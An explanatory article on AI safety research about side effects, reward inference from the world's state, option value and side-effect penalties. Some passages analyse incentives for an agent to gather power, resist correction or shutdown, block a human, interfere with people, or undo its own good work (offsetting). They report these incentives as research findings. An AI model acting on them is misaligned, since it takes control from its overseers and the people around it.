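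The robot therefore needs to know how the world behaves when nobody intervenes. If it didn't know that dust settles on its own, it might conclude from a dusty vase that Alice likes dust. Shah and colleagues gave their robot a correct transition rule and a hand-written list of features.

### A sum over possible pasts

RLSP models Alice as noisily rational at every step, so the probability that she takes an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect after taking it. For any reward weights w, this gives a probability for each sequence of states and actions.

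The robot sees only the state s₀ that it finds on arrival, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have produced it:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past | w), over all pasts that end in s₀.

In the shelf example, with p = 0.1 and β = 1, suppose there is a 50% chance that the human had an errand past the shelf before the robot arrived. If she did, she could have gone around or cut through. The robot finds the vase intact, so either she had no errand or she went around.

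| Past | Probability if the vase is junk | Probability if the human values it |
|---|---|---|
| No errand | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Errand, and she went round | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Total for an intact vase | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Bayes' rule raises p from 0.1 to about 0.17, which isn't enough to stop a robot that averages over its uncertainty about the reward from breaking the vase. The robot would spare the vase if the chance of an errand was above about 63%. If it knew there had been an errand, p would rise to 0.48, the same as if it had watched her take the detour. If it knew there had been two errands, p would be 0.89, and with three it would be 0.985, assuming she decided separately each time.

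Jeon and colleagues apply their general choice model to this kind of evidence by treating the present state as the human's choice from all possible states. They score each state by the average reward of the histories that end in it, weighting every history equally. In the shelf example, this method raises p to 0.48 no matter how unlikely the errand was, because it doesn't account for how often the human had a chance to break the vase.

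With many features and many steps, the robot can't try every set of weights, so RLSP improves its guess gradually. It takes the pasts that end in the observed state and counts each in proportion to its probability under the current guess. It then compares the features of those pasts with the features expected if Alice had acted on the current guess from the same starting point. Features that are more common in the pasts that fit the observed state gain weight, and the others lose it. Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes broken vases. The simulated Alice breaks the vase, but the vase survives in every past that fits the observed state, so RLSP lowers the weight on broken vases. A bell-shaped prior centered on zero keeps each weight near zero unless the evidence moves it.

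### Six tests

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the proxy reward usually left out something Alice wanted. They couldn't learn much from running the robot on the inferred reward alone, since the observed state usually scores highest under that reward and the robot would just stand still. Instead, the robot maximized

inferred reward + λ × proxy reward,

where λ sets the balance between the two. They compared it with a robot that followed the proxy literally and with two that also paid a penalty. One penalty was for any deviation from the observed features. The other, relative reachability, was for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. They tuned the balance for every method, and the RLSP robot knew where Alice had started.

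| Test | Literal proxy | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full proxy | Succeeds | Only with a weak penalty | Only with a weak penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, incomplete proxy | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
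| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first room, RLSP inferred a penalty for broken vases. It also inferred a small reward for standing on carpet, because most of the routes Alice could have taken crossed carpet.

The second room adds a fragile toy train that runs around a track. The robot with the deviation penalty immediately stepped on the train, because a broken train stops changing position. Relative reachability prevented this because nothing can restore a broken train. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because it didn't help explain the state of the room, but penalized breaking the train.

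In the apple test, the proxy reward is zero everywhere. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot continued picking them, which neither penalty gives a robot any reason to do.

The battery test is the most relevant to irreversible actions. The train needs a new battery every 10 steps, and nobody replaces the used ones. There were two batteries at the start and one is left. With the incomplete proxy, which rewards only being at the door, both penalties discouraged the robot from using the last battery, and the train stopped. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train running, so the robot used the battery. RLSP also wrongly inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because the evidence hardly distinguishes the two preferences. A robot using RLSP can thus take an irreversible action if the evidence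 suggests that people want the result.

In the last room, the vase is on the robot's route but far from any sensible route of Alice's. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked straight through the vase. The inference was correct, but it gave the robot no reason to take a slower route. With either penalty, the robot avoided the vase, because neither penalty depends on where Alice had been.

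Shah and colleagues designed these rooms to show the idea's strengths and weaknesses, so we can't estimate from five successes out of six how often RLSP would beat a penalty elsewhere.

### Not knowing when or where the past began

A real robot would rarely know where Alice started. When Shah and colleagues had RLSP treat every starting state as equally likely, the penalty for broken vases shrank, because in many of the possible pasts Alice had no chance to break one. The mistaken reward for carpets disappeared. The reward for apples also shrank, since the basket might already have had some in it. The robot still did well on all of these tests.

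The robot even avoided the distant vase. It considered that Alice might have started at the purple door, in which case her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so it treated the unbroken vase as evidence that she cared about it. In fact she had started in the opposite corner. The robot behaved better because it assigned some probability to a detour she never made, and a designer could not rely on this.

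RLSP also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, almost any reward could explain what little she did, and the robot acts roughly as it would with the proxy alone. If the assumed time is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid but may become too sure of it. In the shelf example, a robot that assumes three errands when there was only one reaches p = 0.985 instead of 0.48.

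For tasks, overestimating the elapsed time has the opposite effect. If the robot assumes that someone had 100 steps and picked only two apples, it will infer that she didn't want apples very much. In the battery room, the same assumption implies that she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, which hardly any reward explains. Shah and colleagues found that performance declined gradually as the assumed time became less accurate, but they caution that this may be specific to their grid worlds. People make long plans, and a robot that arrives in the middle of a renovation might infer that the owner wants scaffolding around the house.

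### Caution from information and caution from uncertainty

RLSP returns a single set of weights, the most probable one given the observed state and the prior. The robot then plans as if those weights were certain. It still walks around the vase because it has learned about Alice's preferences from the observed state, not because it is averse to risk across a range of possible rewards.

We can test whether an agent's caution comes from information about the reward or from uncertainty about it by replacing its beliefs with the mean reward, held with certainty, and seeing whether its behavior changes. A risk-neutral agent with no prospect of learning already acts as if the mean reward were certain, so its behavior stays the same and its caution comes from information. A worst-case planner at p = 0.1 spares the vase while it is unsure but takes the shortcut when given the mean reward, so its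 caution comes from uncertainty.

A robot that is cautious because of what it has learned can therefore remain cautious as it grows more confident. As evidence accumulates that the human values the vase, the average value of the shortcut keeps falling, to −7.85 at p = 0.985, and the robot has the strongest reason to go round when it is certain. Evidence can also remove this caution. If the robot had instead found a similar vase broken on the shelf, the same calculation would have lowered p to about 0.00004.

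Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the full reward posterior, but they planned with the mean of the samples, which again discards the spread. This method was slower and noisier than RLSP, so they did not test it further. They suggest that later work could use the full posterior for risk-averse planning, or to ask Alice about the features it leaves uncertain.

Evidence from the state of the world could also fill gaps left by inverse reward design. A robot that trained in a room without vases could learn about them from an intact vase on a shelf that the designer has had to walk past. It would then not need a risk-averse rule to protect the vase.

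### Larger environments

The sum over pasts is feasible in a small grid, where a computer can work through every state, but not in a realistic environment. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the research paper behind the house-of-cards article, samples likely pasts instead. One neural network predicts which action led to a given state, and another predicts the state before that action. The method alternates between the two to run backward from the observed state. It then runs forward again with the current estimate of the reward and compares the features, as RLSP does. Another network learns the features.

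They tested this method, Deep RLSP, on simulated bodies in a physics simulator. For each task, they trained an agent on the true reward, took a few snapshots while it performed the task, and gave Deep RLSP only those. Each snapshot records the speed of each joint as well as its position. The table gives the true reward earned with ten snapshots, averaged over three runs. The last column shows a simpler method that rewards resemblance to the average snapshot and does not simulate the past.

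| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| One-legged hopper, penalized for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 |

Deep RLSP recovered about half of the possible reward for running forward. The simpler method came close and did much better at running backward, so a snapshot of a running cheetah seems informative enough without any simulated past. The pendulum results varied so much between runs that the average means little. When a fall ended the hopper's run, Deep RLSP earned only 47 out of a possible 3,274.

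Simulating the past made a clearer difference in the grid worlds of Shah and colleagues, where Lindner and colleagues used the original hand-written features. Deep RLSP behaved like the exact algorithm in every room, including the one with the distant vase. The resemblance method discouraged the robot from using up batteries, because it rewarded the state of the room without accounting for how Alice had brought it about. It also failed to protect the vase in the first room. The feature there was the number of broken vases, and because that number was zero in the observed state, the feature got zero weight.

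Deep RLSP also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single snapshot, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. In this task and a jumping task, optimizing the learned reward harder made the behavior worse. The physics experiments measured how well the method copies a skill but didn't test whether it avoids side effects in a complex environment.

Unknown dynamics remain an obstacle. Lindner and colleagues learned the backward models but still used the simulator to run forward. When they replaced it with a learned model, the resulting behavior worked in the model but failed in the real environment. They simulated at most 10 steps into the past for their main results, and 30 steps gave worse results because the errors of the backward model accumulated. A robot would have to reason about much longer pasts to treat a vase that has survived for months as strong evidence that people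 want it intact.

Later work on household robots uses the same source of evidence for a narrower purpose. *ConSOR* (2023) has a robot put away objects in a partly filled pantry, where it must infer from the items already there how the owner sorts them, for example by type of meal. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) adds earlier observations of the user arranging things. *ConSOR* assumes that the existing arrangement matches what the user wants, so it doesn't need to simulate the past. That assumption is reasonable for a pantry, but it leaves out the question RLSP was meant to answer, which is whether a feature of the room reflects anyone's wishes.

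### Combining the inferred reward with the task

Alice deploys a robot because she wants something to change, while the reward inferred from her room mostly favors leaving it alone. How the robot trades these off depends on λ, the weight on the proxy reward, and nothing in the evidence determines its value. If the inferred reward subtracts 4.8 for the lost vase and the proxy adds 2 for the shortcut, the robot spares the vase as long as λ is below 2.4. The right value depends on the scales of the two rewards, which are arbitrary. In their tests, Lindner and colleagues knew that each proxy would lead to bad behavior, so they increased the weight on the inferred reward until the robot did something different. An owner who has forgotten about the vase can't use this method, because she doesn't know that the robot's behavior needs to change.

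Shah and colleagues also tried centering the prior for Alice's reward on the proxy. This assumes that what Alice wants in general resembles what she asks the robot to do, but she probably asks for things that her room doesn't yet provide. Although this method looks more principled than adding the rewards, the two performed about equally well, and adding the rewards was perhaps slightly more robust.

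A better solution might be to separate Alice's own task, such as walking to a different door, from the background conditions she respected while doing it. The robot would keep the conditions and replace the task. Shah and colleagues suggest that this may be possible if several people with different goals have used the same room, because they would share only the background conditions. They also suggest that the robot could tell Alice about a conflict and ask her what to do. Without a separation of this kind, a robot that learns to pick apples may keep picking them when Alice has asked for something else.

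### Conditions that nobody brought about

The state of a room is sometimes a poor guide to what its owner wants. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. In shared spaces, the state results from many people acting at once, each constrained by the others, whereas RLSP assumes a single person.

A more serious gap concerns things that people value but did not produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Its level would be the same whatever Alice wanted, so RLSP learns nothing about its value to her and leaves its weight near zero. This is the same problem as with the distant vase, but the possible loss is far greater. Shah and colleagues consider it minor for household robots but potentially important for more capable systems.

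*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives three reasons why what would happen without an AI agent carries information about human preferences. People have already improved the world, they continue to improve it, and evolution has adapted their preferences to the world they live in. RLSP uses only the first reason. The third explains why people prefer the atmosphere's current oxygen level, and it would give a robot a reason to leave the atmosphere alone even though no person chose its composition.

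The second reason matters for a robot that treats the present state as the ideal. In an illustrative grid world from Marklund and colleagues, people start near a state they like and keep moving closer to it. The course of events without an agent is worth about 7.8, compared with 0 for one unrelated to human preferences. About 4.1 of this comes from the state at the time the agent could be deployed, and 3.7 from what people do afterward. In this example, a robot that kept everything exactly as it found it would lose almost half of the value. Marklund and colleagues chose the assumptions behind these figures for convenience, so the figures don't measure the real world.

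## Keeping options open until the reward is known

A robot that expects to learn more about its reward can have good reason to spare the vase at p = 0.1, even if it is risk-neutral and has no evidence that anyone values the vase. If it breaks the vase now, it can't act on what it learns later. Economists made this argument decades before AI researchers adopted it.

### The cost of an irreversible choice

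Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area before knowing how much people will value it. Development can't be undone, so preserving the area keeps both options open. They showed that even a risk-neutral decision maker should subtract the value of the lost option from the expected benefit of developing now. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, similarly found that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. An agent that plans with the mean reward makes the same replacement.

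In the vase example, waiting reduces the reward by 0.2 but lets the robot learn whether the vase is junk and cut through only if it is, so the expected reward is 2(1 − p) − 0.2. At p = 0.1 this is 1.6, compared with 1 for cutting through at once and 0 for going round. Learning before acting avoids a loss of 8 in one case out of ten, so the value of information is 0.8. Subtracting the 0.2 lost by waiting gives an option value of 0.6.

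This caution comes from uncertainty. A robot certain of the mean reward would get 1 from cutting through now and only 0.8 from waiting first, so it would break the vase.

The robot waits if p is between 0.025 and 0.9. Below that range, the vase is too unlikely to be valuable to justify waiting, and above it, the robot is too unlikely to end up taking the shortcut. Being able to learn doesn't always make the vase safer. At p = 0.3, a robot that can't learn goes round, while one that waits has a 70% chance of learning that the vase is junk and cutting through.

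The argument depends on the loss being hard to undo. Suppose the robot could buy a replacement that fully made up for a broken vase. If the replacement cost less than 4, then at p = 0.1 the robot would cut through at once and replace the vase if the human turned out to value it. The information also has to be reliable. If the human's answer is correct with probability a, waiting is worth 2.6a − 1, so the robot waits only if a is above about 0.77.

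Keeping an option open sometimes requires action. In the earlier example where the vase is already sliding off the shelf, letting it fall loses 1 on average and putting it back loses 2, so a robot that expected to learn nothing would let it fall. Suppose the robot can steady the vase, which loses 0.2, while it finds out whether the vase matters, and then put it back only if it does. This plan loses 0.4 on average, so the robot should steady the vase.

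### The delayed specification game

The vase example has one fixed penalty for waiting. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, extends the reasoning to any MDP with finitely many states and actions. In its delayed specification game, the human reveals the whole reward function at a random time t. The robot can't influence t and learns nothing about the reward before then.

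Turner and colleagues compare this to a driver without a passenger, who might move to a place within easy reach of many likely passengers. Similarly, a restaurant with no customers yet should prepare for a range of orders.

Once the robot knows the reward, it should follow the best policy for it. The harder problem is how to act before then. Suppose the robot follows a policy π until time t. If the true reward is R, its total reward is

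Σ γⁱ R(sᵢ), over the steps i before t, plus γᵗ V*(sₜ, R),

where γ is the discount factor, sᵢ is the state at step i, and V*(s, R) is the most that a robot starting from s can expect to earn if it knows that the reward is R.

Now average over the possible rewards. Before time t, the robot's path can't depend on which reward is true, so R(sᵢ) averages to the mean reward R̄(sᵢ), as in the proof that a risk-neutral agent can plan with the mean. After time t, the robot can follow a different policy for each reward, so the average runs over the best results for each one. With A(s) standing for the average of V*(s, R) over the possible rewards, the value of the policy is

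E[Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ A(sₜ)].

This is the first of the paper's two main theorems. A policy's value splits into the mean reward it collects before the correction and the robot's average ability to optimize the possible rewards afterwards. Turner and colleagues express the second part using POWER, which rescales A and leaves out the reward for the current state.

All of the extra caution comes from A. While the vase is intact, A is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, because the robot will pick the right route whichever reward is true. A robot that must choose one route for both rewards can average at most 1.

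If every state leaves the robot equally able to pursue the possible rewards, A has no effect on the choice, and the robot maximizes the mean reward until it learns more. So expecting a correction makes the robot cautious only if some of its actions would reduce what it can do later.

An action can also be irreversible without reducing A. The robot fetching office supplies would push its crate into the corner even if it expected a correction a minute later, because none of its candidate rewards depends on where the crate is. It preserves an option only if that option would be useful under at least one of its candidate rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty over rewards is hard for a designer to specify.

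### A fixed chance of correction at each step

Suppose the human reveals the true reward with probability q at each step. The probability that she hasn't done so by step i is (1 − q)ⁱ, so the mean reward at step i has weight (1 − q)ⁱγⁱ. The probability that she reveals it exactly at step i is (1 − q)ⁱ⁻¹q, so A(sᵢ) has weight (1 − q)ⁱ⁻¹qγⁱ. Multiplying everything by 1 − q doesn't change how the policies rank, and gives

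Σ [(1 − q)γ]ⁱ × [(1 − q)R̄(sᵢ) + qA(sᵢ)],

apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state.

This is the total reward in an ordinary MDP, with (1 − q)γ as the discount factor and the second bracket as the reward. The paper's second theorem is that a policy optimal in this MDP is also optimal in the original game until the correction arrives. This helps with computation, because efficient methods exist for MDPs, while planning with hidden information is very hard in general. But calculating A still requires working out the best result for each possible reward. Turner and colleagues also rewrite this objective in a form that resembles a side-effect penalty.

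If q is constant, the robot doesn't need to track how long it has waited, because a correction is as likely at the next step as it was at the first. Turner and colleagues recommend a constant q when the designer knows only the average time until a correction, because it adds the least information beyond that average.

For the vase, let discounting at γ = 0.99 replace the fixed waiting cost of 0.2. The value of waiting is then

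2(1 − p) × γq / (1 − γ + γq).

At p = 0.1, cutting through immediately is still worth 1.

| Chance of correction per step, q | Average wait in steps | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.63 | Wait |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1.20 | Wait |
| 0.0126 | 79 | 1.00 | Either |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.90 | Cut through |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.16 | Cut through |

The robot waits only if q is above about 0.0126, the value at which the average wait is about 79 steps. As q approaches 0, A drops out of the calculation, leaving only the mean reward.

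The longest average wait the robot will accept depends on its beliefs and its discount factor γ. It is about 26 steps at p = 0.05 and about 4 steps at p = 0.01. At p = 0.1 with γ = 0.999, it is about 800 steps.

Whether the robot should wait also depends on what else the wait delays. So far, the errand itself has been worth nothing. If completing it by either route is worth an extra 20, waiting postpones that reward too, and the robot waits only if q is above about 0.27, which means an average wait of less than 4 steps. The extra 20 doesn't affect an immediate choice between the routes, because both earn it, but it makes delaying less attractive. A robot with urgent work will therefore take more irreversible actions than an idle one with the same beliefs.

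The robot may also doubt that anyone will correct it. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the human is paying attention, in which case q = 0.1, and a 50% chance that she will never respond. Each step without a correction makes it more likely that she will never respond. After 19 such steps, the chance of a correction at the next step falls below 0.0126, and the robot breaks the vase even though its beliefs about the vase haven't changed.

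### Working while waiting

An agent can do useful work while it waits for information about the reward. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) includes an example that its first author, Rohin Shah, explained on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling, and then finish the pie.

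Suppose the right pie is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, all three fillings are equally likely, and there are only enough ingredients for one pie. The crust takes 30 steps, the filling and baking take another 30, and Alice gets home at step 60. With γ = 0.99, guessing the filling has an expected value of 1.8, and waiting for Alice before starting has an expected value of 3.0. Making the crust first and then waiting for Alice is the best plan, with an expected value of 4.0. The crust earns nothing by itself under any of the possible rewards, but having it ready lets the robot make whichever pie Alice wants in less time.

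In two-phase reward learning, the robot can guess now or learn Alice's preference before it starts, but it can't plan to do part of the work, ask a question and then continue. Shah says assistance games have the advantage because they put learning and acting in the same plan. He adds that this distinction is about how a system behaves, not how it is trained. In principle, developers could use human feedback to train a system that behaves like the robot with the pie crust.

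Shah gives two other advantages. One is that a robot in an assistance game asks a question only if the answer is likely to affect what it does. A robot whose only aim is to learn the reward might also ask where Alice would like to hide if Martians landed, since her answer is part of her reward function. In the vase example, at p = 0.1, an answer about the vase is worth 0.8 if the vase is on the robot's route, and nothing if the robot will never go near the shelf.

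The other advantage is that the robot can learn by watching people while it works. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without having watched someone make a whole pie before.

As Shah says in the interview, the paper describes agents that are optimal for the mathematical model but doesn't cover how to build them. The delayed specification game has the same limit. Turner and colleagues caution that a formal description of an agent that waits and keeps its options open doesn't explain how to train one.

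### Does the Minecraft assistant hold back?

At a larger scale, AssistanceZero, the building assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained in Minecraft, seems to wait for evidence in some cases. When a person starts on a foundation, the assistant watches them dig the outline and then digs out the blocks inside it.

One part of the assistant's neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the human's next actions. The assistant uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of its own and the human's moves. As it searches, it can take into account that the human's later moves will reveal more about the house.

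However, the mean reward could explain the waiting just as well. Each correct change to the building earns 1 and each incorrect change loses 1. If a block has probability c of being correct, placing it is worth 2c − 1 on average, so a risk-neutral assistant that expected to learn nothing more would still not place it when c was below ½. Before the human digs the outline, c may be below ½ for most positions.

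Mistakes in this game are also easy to undo. Removing a wrong block earns back the point lost by placing it, so a mistake mainly wastes time. In one example, the assistant builds the walls one block too high. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then breaks the rest. People in the user study were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. But an assistant that can easily repair its mistakes has less reason to avoid them, so this game is a weak test of option value.

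Doing little is not evidence of caution either. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and these built between 0% and about 7% of the house, depending on the version. Early in training, most of the blocks they placed or broke were wrong. The reward also depended on the human's actions, which made it hard to isolate which of the assistant's own actions had helped. The clearest pattern in the data was that building tended to lose points, so the assistants learned to build almost nothing. From their behavior alone, an observer might have thought they were waiting to learn more.

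AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house, and participants in the user study rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. These results show that an assistant can be useful while it is still unsure of the goal, but not how much it gains from keeping options open. To measure that, researchers would need to compare it with an otherwise identical assistant that plans as if it will learn nothing more about the goal, preferably in a game where some mistakes are permanent.

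### Whose options does the agent preserve?

The quantity A measures the robot's ability to pursue the possible rewards, not the human's. Turner and colleagues warn that it may be a bad idea for an agent to maximize its own POWER in an environment it shares with people. The agent might prevent them from correcting it, or move so far away that they can no longer easily reach it.

Suppose a robot waiting for instructions in an office could collect every key in the building. Holding the keys raises A because the robot could then open whichever door the staff later need it to. But the staff could no longer open the doors themselves. This counts against collecting the keys only if the robot's possible rewards include the staff's interest in having them, and even then the gain in A might outweigh that interest.

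Resistance to correction is less straightforward. In the vase example, a robot that expects the human to reveal the true reward benefits from hearing it sooner. If q is 0.1 near the human and 0 out of earshot, staying is worth 1.63 to the robot and leaving is worth 1, so it would give up as much as 0.63 to stay within earshot. Similar reasoning underlies the off-switch game, a model of a robot that must decide whether to let a human turn it off.

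The robot loses this incentive if it optimizes the MDP version of the game in a world where it can prevent the correction. The reward in that MDP includes qA(s) at every step, whether or not a correction ever arrives. The theorem allows a designer to replace the game with this MDP because it assumes that the robot's actions can't affect when the correction comes. If they can, the robot gets the most reward by staying in a powerful position, which it can't do if it is switched off.

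Laidlaw and colleagues noted a related risk when they tried to make their PPO assistants more active. They changed the reward to count only the assistant's own actions, so the assistant might gain reward by preventing the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

### Preserving the human's options instead

One alternative is to reward the agent for what the human can do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues proposed this in *AvE* (2020), using a quantity called empowerment. Empowerment measures how much influence a person's actions have on the future state of the world. If actions have no random effects, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. The agent maximizes

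original reward + c × the human's empowerment,

where the original reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

In one example, a robot can open doors for a person whose destination it doesn't know. If it tries to infer the destination, it may wrongly conclude that she wants door B and open only that one. A robot that maximizes her empowerment opens doors B and C, which lead to different places. Opening door A or D wouldn't increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C. This robot doesn't need to infer her destination, so a faulty model of her choices can't cause it to infer the wrong one.

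Under the same rule, the robot in the office leaves the keys with the staff, because taking them would reduce the number of places the staff can reach. The rule can also protect the vase. The human can keep or break an intact vase, which gives her one bit of empowerment, but a broken vase leaves her one possibility, which is zero bits. Since the shortcut is worth 2, the robot goes around the vase if c is above 2.

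But p has no role in this calculation. The robot treats a junk vase like a treasured one, even when it knows that the treasured one is priceless. An agent that maximizes A for the possible rewards gives more weight to the options that people are more likely to want, whereas empowerment counts every reachable state equally. People also sometimes want fewer options, as when a parent asks for a fence to make a pond harder for a child to reach.

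Empowerment is also hard to compute outside small worlds, so Du and colleagues developed a faster approximation. *AvE* reports that this method worked in a user study where people shared control with the assistant on a difficult simulated task. The study tested whether the assistant could help people with that task, but not whether it would avoid gathering power for itself or protect things that people might want later.

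*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) identifies another limitation of earlier assistance methods, which considered the effects of a person's actions over only one time step. Such a method could miss the value of a key that lies several steps away from the door it opens. The paper instead estimates empowerment over many steps, using a neural network that learns which future states tend to follow from a person's actions. The longer horizon matters for irreversible actions because the person may not need an option until long after the agent has removed it.

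## Explicit penalties for side effects

A side-effect penalty can protect the vase even if the robot is certain of its reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the penalized reward as

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the state the robot has reached, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far s deviates from s′. The coefficient β sets how much the deviation counts. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds a robot saves by walking into a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

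### Four measures in a six-cell world

Suppose a robot moves around a grid with two rows of three cells. It starts in the top left cell, with a vase in the top middle cell and a parcel in the top right cell. The robot's task is to pick up the parcel. The direct route takes two steps and breaks the vase, while the detour along the bottom row takes four. A state consists of the robot's position, whether the vase is intact, and whether the parcel is still there. The robot can reach all 20 possible states from the start.

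A reversibility penalty depends only on whether the robot can get back to its starting state s₀. Let R(x; y) be the highest average of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y. With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is

d = 1 − R(s; s₀).

If the robot only had to visit the top right cell, the penalty would be 0 for the detour and 1 for the direct route. But the robot can't put the parcel back, so the penalty is 1 on both routes, and the robot breaks the vase to save time. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe the same problem in a kitchen. Breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire both make the starting state unreachable, so once the task requires breaking an egg, the penalty no longer discourages the fire.

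Relative reachability, which the 2018 paper proposed, counts every state that has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states. A robot that did nothing would still be at the start, so s′ is the starting state here. After the detour, 9 of the 20 states are out of reach, namely those in which the parcel is still in place. The penalty is 0.45. After the direct route 14 are out of reach, and the penalty is 0.70.

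Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the robot could earn under the i-th auxiliary reward after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for each action is

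λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The coefficient is λ, and the baseline is one step of inaction. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, with γ = 0.99. The first gives 1 per step while the vase is intact, the second while it is broken, and the third while the robot is in its starting corner. Stepping onto the vase changes the total the robot could collect from 100 to 0 for the first reward, from 99 to 100 for the second, and from 100 to 99 for the third. These changes add up to 102, and dividing by the sum of the original totals, 299, gives a penalty of 0.34. The penalty for each step of the detour is only about 0.007, because the step moves the robot slightly nearer to some things and further from others.

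The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the robot to do something else afterwards. It adds a reward for being able to do so:

β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Each future task i is to reach one particular state, F(i) is its probability, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the robot would need from s. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. If all 20 states are equally likely goals and γ is close to 1, the sum is the fraction of states still within reach, which is 0.55 after the detour and 0.30 after the direct route. If returning to the start were the only possible future task, this would be a reversibility reward.

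| Measure, without its coefficient | Detour | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| AUP penalty, added up over the route | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Future-task reward | 0.55 | 0.30 |

If the direct route saves time worth 2, as it does at the shelf, relative reachability and the future-task reward protect the vase when β is above 8, and AUP protects it when λ is above about 6.3.

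### Comparing the robot with what would have happened anyway

The six-cell world changes only when the robot acts. In a world where other things change too, the robot may try to stop them.

Suppose the parcel is a lunch that its owner is about to eat, and the robot has no task. If the robot lets the owner eat, 11 of the 20 states remain reachable, and the future-task reward is 0.55β. If it could keep the lunch away from the owner, all 20 would remain reachable, and the reward would be β. The robot would therefore gain by taking the lunch, because future tasks might involve it.

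The remedy is a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, that represents the default course of events. The robot imagines a second robot that has followed this policy from the beginning and is now in state s′. For each future task, it earns credit only once both robots have reached the goal:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))].

The lunch is gone in the second robot's world, so tasks that require it give no reward. The first robot now gets a reward of 0.55β whether or not it stops the person.

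Krakovna and colleagues use this idea to define an interference incentive, which exists if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the auxiliary reward is the only reward. In their two-state example, the world changes irreversibly from the first state to the second if the robot does nothing. Without the filter, a robot with γ = 0.99 prefers to block the change unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be a future goal.

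They prove that the filtered reward creates no interference incentive in a deterministic world. Since max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)) is at least Nᵢ(s′), the robot can't earn more at any step than it would in the baseline state, and it earns exactly that much by following the baseline. In such worlds, the filtered reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

The result does not carry over directly to worlds with chance events. Suppose a person walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the rest, so it needs to know which case it is in. A simulator can replay the same random events with an idle robot, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

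Running the baseline from the beginning also causes a problem, which the 2018 paper calls offsetting. In one test, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break unless the robot takes it off, and the robot earns a reward for doing so. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

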